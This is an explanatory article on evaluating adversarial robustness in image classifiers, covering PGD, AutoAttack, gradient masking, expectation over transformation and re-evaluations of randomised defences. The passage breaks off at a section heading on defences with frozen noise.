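# Random baselines in adversarial robustness evaluation: telling real defence from randomness and gradient masking

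## What does a robustness score measure, and how can it mislead?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The input is usually a photograph. Changing each pixel by an amount too small to notice can make a classifier that recognised a cat label it a truck instead. Researchers have known of such inputs for more than a decade and have proposed many defences, which are changes to a model or its training meant to make the model harder to fool.

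An evaluator scores a defence by attacking the model and measuring its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs it still classifies correctly after an attack. Undefended networks do very badly. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that a standard network correctly labels 94.78% of ordinary test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, but 0% of attacked ones.

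An attack can fail because the model is hard to fool. It can also fail because, for example, the model's outputs were random or the gradients that guided the attack pointed in the wrong direction. The robustness score then goes up although the model is as easy to fool as before. Much of the work on robustness evaluation consists of telling these cases apart.

### What the attacker may do

Every evaluation starts from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. The attacker may replace an input $x$ with any $x+\delta$ as long as the size of $\delta$, under a stated norm, is at most the attack radius ε. For images, the most common norm is $\ell_\infty$, the largest change to any single pixel value. The usual radius on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, so the attacker may raise or lower each of an image's 3,072 colour values by up to about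 3% of the full range.

Real attackers do not keep to the limits set by a threat model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledge this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* but still defend such limits. They argue that a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker, and that a precise threat model makes it possible to disprove a claim of robustness.

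NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system and black-box when the attacker has little or none, and may only be able to send inputs and read outputs. White-box attacks are less realistic, but evaluators prefer them because they test the worst case and because of a principle Carlini and colleagues take from cryptography, that a defence should hold up even against someone who knows exactly how it works. An attack designed with that knowledge is an adaptive attack. If a model draws fresh random numbers for each prediction, the defender may still keep them secret, provided the attacker knows the distribution they come from.

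White-box access matters so much because it gives an attacker gradients. The loss measures how wrong the model's answer is, and its gradient with respect to the input shows whether slightly raising each pixel value would make the answer better or worse. One backward pass through the network computes this gradient for every pixel. An attacker without white-box access can estimate the same gradient by slightly changing one colour value at a time, but this takes 120,001 queries for a single image of 200 by 200 pixels, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023).

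### A minimum that nobody can compute

Write $f(x)$ for the label that the model gives to input $x$, and $y_i$ for the correct label of test input $x_i$. With $n$ test inputs, the true robust accuracy at radius ε is

$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\right].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong. The minimum is therefore 0 if at least one $\delta$ within the radius makes the model wrong.

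A real attack does not compute this minimum. It tries some perturbations and returns one of them, $\hat\delta_i$, and the evaluator checks the model's answer there. The value at any one point cannot be lower than the minimum over all points, so

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\hat\delta_i)=y_i\right]\;\ge\;\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon).$$

The measured score is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. If an attack leaves 600 of 1,000 images correctly classified, true robust accuracy is at most 60% and could be zero, but the score does not show how far below 60% it is. Adding a second attack, and counting an image as robust only if it survives both, can lower the score but never raise it.

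Drawing a larger random sample gives a better estimate of ordinary accuracy, but this does not work for robustness. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random draws have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing even one failure, but an attacker who searches on purpose may find one quickly. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of defences, notes that calculating robustness exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. Certification methods give a lower bound by proving that no permitted change to particular inputs can fool the model, but these bounds are often far too pessimistic. Most published comparisons therefore rely on upper bounds obtained from attacks, which are loose when the attack is weak.

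### Projected gradient descent and AutoAttack

The attack behind a large share of published scores is projected gradient descent (PGD), and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as the standard. PGD swaps the yes-or-no question of whether the label changes for a smoother one, how high the loss $L$ can go, and climbs:

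$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\right).$$

The attack changes only the image and keeps the model's weights $\theta$ fixed. It begins at the original image or at a random point within the radius. It computes the gradient of the loss at the current point, keeps only the sign for each pixel, and moves every pixel by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any pixel outside its permitted range back to the nearest edge of that range. Suppose a pixel started at 100 on the 0–255 scale, with a radius of 8 and a step of 2. If it is now at 107 and the sign is positive, the step moves it to 109 and the projection returns it to 108. The attack repeats this update tens or hundreds of times. It is called a descent method because it descends on the negative of the loss. An older attack, the fast gradient sign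 method, takes a single step of length ε.

Mądry and colleagues had evidence for their trust in PGD. For each of five images, they restarted it from 100,000 random points, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find much better solutions. But the conjecture doesn't extend to other kinds of attack, so it gives no assurance of robustness when a model's gradients don't help an attacker find adversarial examples.

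PGD can also fail because of its fixed step size and its usual loss function, cross-entropy, according to *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020). The paper introduced AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, which halves its step size when progress stalls. One version tries to increase the cross-entropy loss, and the other tries to increase a loss that is unaffected by multiplying all the model's raw scores by a constant. The third attack, FAB, uses gradients to look for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square, tries random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

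Croce and Hein ran the package on 49 deterministic models from published defence papers. For all but one model, the score was lower than the paper had reported, and for 13 it was more than ten percentage points lower. The score of one defence for handwritten digits fell from 64.25% to zero. Mądry and colleagues used adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples that PGD generates along the way. Most researchers regard this defence as sound, but the score of their CIFAR-10 model still fell from 47.04% to 44.04%.

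The software that Croce and Hein distribute has a separate setting, called "rand", for models with random outputs. It runs only the two Auto-PGD attacks and averages each gradient over 20 draws of the model's randomness, a technique known as expectation over transformation (EOT). It omits FAB with good reason, because FAB returns points right at the border of the wrong class, where the next random draw may well undo the misclassification. It also omits Square, although the original paper used a modified Square on randomised models. An evaluator who runs the setting as supplied therefore has no attack that works without gradients, and would want one if the gradients were unreliable.

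### Gradient masking

Gradient masking is the property of a model whose gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist. A toy case with a single input value shows what happens. Let the radius be 1 and let the loss, as a function of the change $\delta$, be

$$L(\delta)=\begin{cases}0.1 & \text{if } \delta<0.6\\ 5 & \text{if } \delta\ge 0.6,\end{cases}$$

where the model answers correctly on the low stretch and wrongly on the high one. At the original input the loss is perfectly flat. The gradient is zero, its sign is zero, and PGD stays where it is for as many rounds as the evaluator cares to pay for. The evaluator records a failed attack. Now compare a second model whose loss is 0.1 all the way from −1 to 1, so that it really is robust. PGD behaves identically on both and gives both the same score, yet anyone who tries $\delta=0.7$ on the first model has broken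 it.

The problem is worse if the low stretch slopes gently upward to the left, because PGD then moves left, away from the cliff, while the loss steadily rises. Random restarts would solve this in the toy example, since one start in five lands beyond the cliff, but they help much less with images. If 100 pixels all had to start in the right fifth of their ranges, the chance for one random start would be about $10^{-70}$.

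Real networks can have this shape just because their raw scores are very large. One of the CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested classifies 81.30% of clean images correctly. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss left its accuracy at 79.67%, which looks like near-perfect robustness, but the full AutoAttack package reduced it to 40.22%. The model's large scores gave the correct class a probability of almost exactly 1, and the cross-entropy gradient then becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Plain PGD started to work after Croce and Hein divided the raw scores by a constant, which changes none of the model's decisions.

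Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, sorted the ways in which a defence can produce masking into three forms:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or incorrect. A defence causes them with a step that has no useful derivative, such as rounding, or by accident through numerical instability.
- **Stochastic gradients** come from a network that is itself random, or from random changes to the input before classification. An attacker who computes one gradient gets the gradient of one draw, and the next prediction uses another.
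- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** typically come from defences that run a network many times over, each time on its own previous output. The whole chain acts like one extremely deep network, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or blows up on its way back through it.

In all of these cases, the attacker has lost information that helped it find inputs that fool the model, but there may be just as many of those inputs as before.

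### The 2018 survey of broken defences

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner then examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, one of the main machine-learning conferences, that were claimed to have white-box robustness but had no mathematical proof of it. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, while keeping to the threat model in each defence's paper. Accuracy under attack fell to 0% for four of the six, and to 5% and 9% for the other two. The partially broken defence, designed for handwritten digits, kept 55%. The two defences that did not rely on masking were both forms of adversarial training, and the version by Mądry and colleagues had 47% accuracy under attack.

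Against shattered gradients the main weapon was Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). A neural network computes its answer in a forward pass and its gradient in a backward pass. BPDA leaves the forward pass alone, so the attack always sees what the defended model really does. On the backward pass it replaces the troublesome component with a smooth function that behaves roughly alike. In the simplest case the defence is a preprocessing step $g$ that cleans the image before an ordinary classifier $f$ sees it. A cleaned image looks much like the original, $g(x)\approx x$, so the attacker can pretend that the derivative of $g$ is 1:

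$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}}\;\approx\;\nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

The attack cleans the current image, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned version, and applies that gradient to the uncleaned one. Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of JPEG compression, whose rounding step blocks gradients. The attack still works there because a compressed photograph is nearly the same as the original. The gradient is slightly wrong each time, so the attack needs more steps. The attack replaces the cleaning step with a smooth substitute only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute on the forward pass too, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times weaker against another.

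All nine papers argued that their defences withstood adaptive white-box attacks, which was reasonable care by the standards of their day. But a defender has to show that no attack works, and these defenders stopped looking too early. The problem persists. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), a study of classifiers that compare an input with stored training examples, used a gradient-free attack to check for gradient masking and found it in one of the model types it examined. *Position* (2025), a paper mainly about attacks on language models, describes progress even on small-perturbation problems as slow and often held back by evaluations that lack rigour.

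### Three sources of chance

Randomness in the model is one of the three forms of gradient masking, but chance also affects other parts of an evaluation, and each source of randomness needs to be handled differently.

The *training seed* sets things like the network's initial weights and the order in which it sees the training data. Training the same defence from two seeds produces two different models, each with its own true robust accuracy. Judging the method therefore requires training several copies and looking at the average and spread of their robust accuracy.

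The *evaluation seed* sets the random choices in the attack, such as PGD's starting point or the changes that Square tries. It doesn't affect the model or its true robust accuracy, so an unlucky seed only means that the attack missed an adversarial example. For a deterministic model, the evaluator should therefore keep the worst result for each image over all seeds, because averaging would count the attack's misses as robustness.

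*Inference randomness* is the fresh draw that a randomised model makes at every prediction. The same altered image can get the right label on one prediction and a wrong one on the next, so the definition of robust accuracy has to use the probability of a correct label instead of a yes-or-no indicator. Croce and colleagues exclude randomised models from their leaderboard partly for this reason. AutoAttack uses a single prediction to decide whether a candidate image is adversarial. In *AutoAttackFix*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) changed it to test each candidate 20 times and keep the one with the lowest accuracy. This raised the attack's success rate by up to ten points against defences that use a generative diffusion model to clean the input.

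Repeating a run shows how much chance moves the score, but a small spread doesn't show that the score is accurate. If a defence causes an attack to miss adversarial examples in one run, it will probably do so in much the same way in the others, so the scores can agree closely and all be too high. In nine evaluations of randomised defences in Croce and Hein's survey, the standard deviation of AutoAttack's score over five runs was never above 0.85 points. The figures published in the defence papers were still too high by between 5.9 and 37.7 points.

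### Controls

A control can reveal errors that repeating the evaluation cannot. It is a case whose right answer the evaluator already knows, run through the same evaluation as the defence. An undefended CIFAR-10 network, for example, should score close to 0% at the usual perturbation radius. If it scores 30%, the attack is too weak or the code has a bug. Another control removes the limit on the perturbation size, ε. The attacker can then replace a picture of a cat with one of a truck, so any classifier should score 0%.

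A control is informative only if it shares the feature under suspicion. Defeating an ordinary, smooth network with PGD shows that the attack works on smooth networks, but it would still fail on the flat loss with the cliff. For a defence with a random layer, a useful control keeps the layer and changes something else, for instance by fixing its random draws or leaving its weights untrained, so that the evaluator knows what the score should be.

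## Why does a random model look hard to attack?

Some random defences resize the image by a random amount, some switch off random parts of the network, and some fill part of the network with random weights. They all draw new random values for every prediction, so PGD's steps are partly noise, and an image that fools the model once may not fool it again.

Together these effects can hide a strong adversarial example. Suppose one permitted change to an image would cause a wrong label on 95% of draws. An attack with noisy gradients may miss it and instead test images that are each misclassified on only 10% of draws. If the attack tests 100 of these once each, at least one will almost certainly be misclassified. If the attack stops at the first error, it returns an image that the model classifies correctly nine times out of ten, so the evaluator will usually count a failed attack.

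### Expectation over transformation

The standard remedy is EOT. Write $f_\theta$ for the model under the random draw $\theta$. An attacker who cannot know the next draw looks for the change that does the most damage on average:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\right].$$

PGD needs the gradient of this average, which nobody can compute exactly if there are too many possible draws. But the attacker can exchange the gradient and the expectation, and then estimate the result from $m$ draws:

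$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[L(f_\theta(x),y)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y)\right]\approx\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_x L(f_{\theta_j}(x),y).$$

The exchange works because an expectation is a weighted sum, and the slope of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the slopes. It requires that the probabilities of the draws do not depend on the image and that the loss under each draw does not jump. A defence that rounds pixel values violates the second condition, and because every gradient is zero, their average is zero too. Athalye and colleagues therefore combined EOT with BPDA, their smooth substitute for the backward pass, against defences that were both random and non-differentiable.

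Averaging the gradient over more of the model's random draws makes its sign more reliable. Suppose one coordinate of the gradient is normally distributed over the draws, with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1. PGD uses only the sign, which should be positive. The average of $m$ samples has standard deviation $1/\sqrt{m}$, so the chance of a correct sign is $\Phi(0.1\sqrt{m})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This chance is about 54% with one sample, 67% with 20, 84% with 100 and 98% with 400.

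With the 20 samples of AutoAttack's "rand" setting, an attack in this example would push one pixel in three the wrong way. If the mean were 0.01 instead of 0.1, 20 samples would give the right direction only 52% of the time, and reaching 98% would take 40,000. The number of samples needed grows with the square of the noise-to-signal ratio, so no fixed number is safe for every defence. The evaluator can't tell from the output that there were too few samples, because the attack still runs to the end, returns images within the radius and produces a believable score.

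Published curves show the effect. *DRIFT* (2025) tests its randomised defence with 5, 10 and 20 samples per step, and robust accuracy fell with each increase at every radius. At a radius of 8/255, it fell by about 19 points from 5 to 20 samples, including 6.34 points from 10 to 20. In *DIGN* (2026), the accuracy of a defence that adds noise fell from 74.90% with 5 samples to 70.33% with 20 and 68.67% with 30, and was still falling. When the same model also filtered its inputs, the curve flattened after 10 samples, at around 80%. A flat curve means that more averaging no longer changes the result, but the averaged gradient may still not help the attack.

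*Stochastic Security* (2020) reports that evaluators typically used around 10 to 30 samples. It argues that a fair test should target the averaged classifier and use enough samples to approximate it well.

### Resizing, padding and dropped activations

One early defence, by Xie and colleagues, enlarges a 299 by 299 pixel image to a random size of up to 330 pixels and places it at a random position in a 331 by 331 frame. This gives about 12,500 combinations of size and position. Their strongest attack optimised the image against a small fixed set of these combinations and left accuracy at 32.8%. They said that optimising against many more was computationally impossible.

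Athalye and colleagues found that the defenders' attack had overfitted to its small set of combinations. EOT estimates the average over all combinations by drawing a fresh sample at each step, so it doesn't need to try every one. EOT reduced accuracy to 0%, even though an attack counted as successful only if the model was wrong all ten times it was tested.

Stochastic activation pruning, by Dhillon and colleagues, makes the network itself random. At each layer it sets some of the activations, the numbers passed on to the next layer, to zero, with probabilities that depend on their size. Dhillon and colleagues had tested it only with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients per step and fixed a numerical fault, a division by numbers close to zero. Accuracy fell to 0% at a radius of 0.031. Averaging gradients only approximates the gradient of the expected output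 here, because the image affects which activations survive, but the approximation was good enough for the attack.

Later work showed that the attacks on these defences didn't need EOT. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues repeated the successful attacks on five random defences with one random draw per step, changing only the number and size of the steps. The attacks still succeeded on 96.1% to 100% of images. For resizing and padding, 200 gradient computations per image were enough, instead of 30,000.

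Gao and colleagues' explanation is that many small steps average out the noise by themselves. A simple model shows why the steps have to be small. In this model, a pixel can move at most 8 units from its original value, in steps of 2, and each noisy gradient has a 54% chance of pointing the right way. The pixel wanders among nine positions. In the long run it is on the correct side of its original value 62% of the time and on the wrong side 28% of the time. Extra steps don't improve this, because any movement past a limit is lost.

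Gao and colleagues used steps of 0.1 on two of the five defences, which gives the pixel 161 possible positions. After a few thousand steps of this size, the pixel is almost always close to the correct limit. An evaluator who raises only the number of steps and keeps the step size at 2 could therefore see a stable score and wrongly conclude that the attack cannot be improved.

EOT does help when there is more randomness. Gao and colleagues compared two attacks on a classifier that adds strong Gaussian noise to its input. Both attacks tried to force a particular wrong label, and each computed 1,000 gradients. The attack that took 100 steps with ten samples per step succeeded on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for the attack that took 1,000 steps with one sample per step.

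### Larger sets of transformations

Defenders responded to early failures by adding more randomness. Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) applies a random selection of blurs, crops, colour shifts, noise and other changes in random order. Raff and colleagues, who created it, reported 24 times the robust accuracy of earlier defences. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner rebuilt BaRT in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) and found that the original evaluation had a weakness besides randomness.

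Some of BaRT's transformations have no useful gradient, so its creators trained a small network to approximate each transformation and took gradients from these networks. The approximations were poor because each output pixel could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, so the network could not reproduce a crop that moves pixels much further. An attack of this kind left the rebuilt defence with 52.32% accuracy. Using exact gradients wherever they existed reduced that to 25.24%.

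Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest defence of this type that they could, using only transformations with exact gradients and tuning their settings by automated search. They attacked it on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes:

| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.12% | 89.04% |
| Ordinary EOT | 33.83% | 70.79% |
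| AutoAttack with 10 samples | 61.13% | 85.46% |
| New attack | 29.91% | 6.34% |

On Imagenette, relying on ordinary EOT would have overstated accuracy under attack by more than 64 points. AutoAttack did even worse, partly because it usually stops at the first misclassification. Its "rand" setting left accuracy at 88.62%, barely below the accuracy with no attack.

The new attack makes the gradient less noisy without relying on more samples. Ordinary EOT averages the losses computed for each draw. Sitawarin and colleagues instead averaged the model's raw scores over the draws, then computed the loss as the highest average score among the wrong classes minus the correct class's average score. They also gave more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections, and combined each new gradient with running averages of earlier ones. All of these changes mattered, since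 accuracy fell only to 23% with the running averages alone and only to 51% without them.

On CIFAR-10, the random defence kept 29.91% accuracy under attack, so the randomness may give some real protection there. But a deterministic model with ordinary adversarial training kept 45.30% in the same comparison, and the random defence reached only 41.30% when adversarial training was added.

Gao and colleagues give a reason to expect such results. Random transformations make an ordinary classifier less accurate, so defenders train it on transformed images to make its predictions less sensitive to the transformations. But if the transformations no longer affect its predictions at all, the classifier is as easy to attack as it was without them. In their experiments with up to six of BaRT's transformations, retraining raised accuracy above 90%, and attack success rose to nearly 100%.

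They also proved the trade-off in a small model. The input is a single number, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 around +1 for one class and around −1 for the other. The undefended classifier looks only at the sign. The defence adds random noise with mean 1 and standard deviation σ before classification. For σ = 1 and an attack radius of 0.5, their formulas give these values:

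| Classifier | Correct before attack | Share of those still correct after attack | Correct after attack, out of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise added, no retraining | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise added, retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Retrained, majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the middle column of percentages, where noise seems to help. The last column counts every input, including those the classifier got wrong before any attack, and there the noise only does harm. The apparent gain comes from discarding inputs near the boundary that the noisy classifier already gets wrong without an attack. Majority voting restores the lost accuracy but removes the apparent gain.

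Randomness can still slow down an attacker who has few queries and no access to gradients. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports that noise inside the network helped against such attackers. Averaging 5 or 10 queries at a time weakened the protection but did not remove it. Randomness has a much worse record against attackers with full access to the model. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concludes that defences rarely benefit from randomness added without a principled reason.

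### Random weights at inference

Two defences from 2023 put the randomness into the weights. In *Adversarial Robustness via Random Projection Filters*, Dong and Xu replaced some of the filters in a network's first layer. Filters are small grids of weights that slide over the image. In their main design, three quarters of the first layer's filters hold untrained random numbers, which the network redraws for every prediction. The remaining layers can still learn from the random filters' output because random projections roughly preserve the distances between points, a classical result known as the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. Dong and Xu trained those layers with adversarial training.

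Constrained Trainable Random Weight (CTRW), proposed by Ma, Dong and Xu, in *Adversarial Robustness through Random Weight Sampling*, multiplies the values entering a layer by random weights

$$W=\mu+\sigma\odot z,$$

where $z$ is fresh standard normal noise and ⊙ means multiplication element by element. Training adjusts both the means $\mu$ and the standard deviations $\sigma$. A lower limit on the total of $\sigma$ keeps the weights random enough for gradients from different draws to point in different directions, and the theory also gives an upper limit, beyond which ordinary accuracy would suffer.

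Both papers report large gains over adversarial training alone. These are the scores for a large network, WideResNet-34, on CIFAR-10 at the usual radius:

| Defence | One-step attack | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 60.65% | 55.06% | 52.24% |
| Random Projection Filters | 63.95% | 63.71% | 68.71% |
| CTRW | 66.72% | 71.34% | 74.23% |

The order of the attacks is suspicious. Stronger attacks should give lower scores, and they do for the ordinary network. For CTRW the order is completely reversed, so the crudest attack works best and AutoAttack works worst. AutoAttack also does worse than PGD against Random Projection Filters.

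The attack setup probably explains much of this. Ma and colleagues describe a procedure in which the attacker draws one set of random weights and keeps it for every step, in effect using a single gradient sample. The final prediction then uses a new set. Twenty small steps can exploit details specific to one draw, while one large step follows a coarser direction that other draws are more likely to share. Dong and Xu also draw separate weights for the attack and the prediction. Neither team reports using EOT or states which version of AutoAttack it ran.

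EOT requires an attacker to know only the distribution of the random draws, not the next draw, which both papers argue an attacker can't know. Gradients from different draws don't have to be similar either. If every coordinate of the gradient has a mean of size 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, two gradients have an average cosine similarity of only about 0.01, so they are nearly perpendicular. Averaging 400 of them still gives the correct sign for 98% of the coordinates.

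Ma and colleagues also trained a version without the lower limit on $\sigma$, and training shrank $\sigma$ almost to zero, so the weights hardly varied. On a smaller network, ResNet-18, this version scored 54.59% under PGD, against 69.48% for the full defence and 52.16% for adversarial training alone. Most of the gain therefore disappeared along with the randomness. The gain could still be real, since the defence is designed to work through randomness, but an attack with proper averaging is essential to test it. It would also be useful to test a fixed-seed twin, a copy that uses the same random weights every time.

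No one seems to have independently re-evaluated either defence, so their true robustness remains unknown. Other researchers have still built on Random Projection Filters. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes a version that fixes the random filters before training and takes a majority vote of several such models. This is a different defence, so it doesn't test the original. *Effective and Robust Multimodal Medical Image Analysis* (2026) uses the filters on medical images, and *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) combines freshly drawn filters with a second source of noise.

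### The "Ensemble everything everywhere" case

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) presents a recent random defence that did get a thorough re-evaluation. The defence takes inspiration from the eye, which constantly makes tiny movements and sees most of a scene blurred. The model turns each CIFAR image into four versions that are 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels per side. It adds random noise to each version, shifts it by a random amount of up to three pixels, and makes small random changes to its contrast and colour. It then enlarges the smaller versions to full size and feeds all four to the network as a single stack.

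The second part of the design is an ensemble inside a single network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan noticed that when an attack makes a network misclassify a dog as a car, the network's middle layers still mostly represent a dog. They attached a small classifier to each of several layers and combined the predictions using a rule called CrossMax, which first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores so that no overconfident layer can dominate. It then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers from all of that class's scores. Finally, it takes a middling score for each class, such as the third highest, so that an attacker gains nothing by pushing a single layer to an extreme.

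Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that, without adversarial training, accuracy under AutoAttack at a radius of 8/255 was about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Adding some adversarial training raised the figures to about 78% and 51%, better than any model on the public leaderboard. They also found that when they changed an image to make the model assign it to a particular class, the changes resembled that class to a human eye, as they often do in robust models, which suggested that the gradients were meaningful.

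In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the model with the released code, which produces smaller models than the best in the original paper. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100. They then plotted the loss on a two-dimensional slice through the space of images and found many small spikes and dips where an attack could get stuck. Using the same random draw for every prediction made the surface much smoother, so randomness caused most of the spikes. Averaging over many draws also removed the largest ones.

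CrossMax masked the gradients as well. Because it picks out individual scores, small changes to the image can switch which layer determines the result. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked that easier model, and tested the resulting images on the original defence. This is legitimate, because an attacker may find an image in any way as long as it fools the real model. The attack grew stronger in stages:

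| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on the version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with further tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of two tuned attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The further tuning used more steps, up to 100 draws per gradient, and a different loss function. In a separate test with Auto-PGD, accuracy no longer fell consistently beyond 100 draws. The evaluators used only 100 test images, so the final CIFAR-10 figure has a standard error of about three points, which is small compared with the fall of 51 points. Meaningful-looking gradients were weak evidence of robustness, and many of the successful attacks also made changes that looked meaningful.

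The first version of this re-evaluation had a serious error. The attack ran in several stages, and the code measured each stage's change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. After ten stages, a pixel could have changed by ten times the permitted 8/255, or almost a third of the full range. After Fort found the bug, Zhang and colleagues corrected their claims and combined their work with an independent evaluation by Schlarmann, Croce and Hein.

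A measured score is an upper bound on robust accuracy only if every altered image stays within the radius, so this bug could make a good defence look broken. The corrected PGD attack saves its images to disk, and a separate program compares them with the original images and runs them through the original defence. It contains none of the attack code, so the comparison will reveal any mistake in how the attack measures distance.

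### Smoothing the loss surface

EOT averages over the model's random draws at one image. If the loss surface remains rough after that, the exact gradient at that image can still be misleading. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, therefore also averaged over nearby images:

$$\tilde L(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\left[L(f(x+\eta),y)\right],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,s^2I).$$

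The attack adds Gaussian noise to several copies of the current image, computes a gradient for each copy, and follows the average. The right noise level $s$ depends on the loss surface. If $s$ is too small, the copies all sit on the same spike, and if it is too large, they are too far from the current image to be informative. For a random model, the attack also averages over several draws of the model's randomness for each copy.

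Smoothing also works on deterministic defences, where EOT makes no difference. One of these, k-Winner-Takes-All, uses a discontinuous function inside the network. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 48.2% under ordinary 100-step PGD to 30.7% with smoothing. Against Weight-Covariance Alignment, a defence that adds random noise inside the network, smoothing on top of EOT reduced accuracy from 58.6% to 37.6%.

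Eustratiadis and colleagues also tested the two kinds of averaging separately, with ten attack steps. Against Parametric Noise Injection, another random defence, accuracy was 50.6% with neither, 49.1% with 16 draws, 48.7% with 16 nearby images, and 34.8% with both. They concluded that the methods complement each other. But using both takes 256 gradients per step instead of 16, so part of the attack's gain may come from more averaging. They also tried up to 32 samples of either kind alone, and neither matched the combination, but 32 is far fewer than 256.

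Averaging gradients also cannot help where the loss is flat and then suddenly jumps. Smoothing such a loss produces a slope, but averaging gradients cannot detect it because the gradient at each nearby image is zero. The attacker has to compare loss values instead. Eustratiadis and colleagues built a gradient-free version of their attack that does this, and it reduced accuracy for all six defences they tested.

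## What remains of a random defence when its randomness is fixed?

To measure how much a defence depends on its randomness, an evaluator can draw one set of random numbers, use it for every prediction, and attack the resulting deterministic model, called the fixed-seed twin. The twin has the same weights and processing steps as the original, but PGD now gets the same gradient each time it evaluates the same input. If the random defence scores 70% and its twin 30%, fixing the randomness removed 40 points.

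Carlini and colleagues recommended fixing the randomness in 2019, mainly as a test of the attack. If an attack fails even against one fixed draw, it is probably not working correctly, and the evaluator should repair it. Once it succeeds, the evaluator can gradually restore the randomness and check that the success rate starts to fall. The attacker must know the fixed draw, because anyone who queries the model may be able to work out a value that never changes.

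The 40 missing points need careful reading, because the twin's attacker has an advantage that nobody has against the original. Let $c_\xi(\delta)$ be 1 if the model is right about an image changed by $\delta$ under the random draw $\xi$, and 0 if it is wrong. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\min_{\delta} c_\xi(\delta)\right]\;\le\;\min_{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[c_\xi(\delta)\right].$$

The left side is the twin's true robustness averaged over seeds, where the attacker sees the draw before picking the best change for it. The right side is the random model's true robustness, where the attacker must pick one change before the draw. Suppose two draws are equally likely, and one permitted change fools only the first while another fools only the second. Every twin then scores 0%, but the random model is right half the time, whichever change the attacker picks.

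So some of the 40 points may be real protection, and the rest may come from an attack that was poorly suited to noise. Testing the twin doesn't show how many points come from each, but a better attack on the random version can, since any points it takes off the 70% were never protection.

### Three defences with frozen noise

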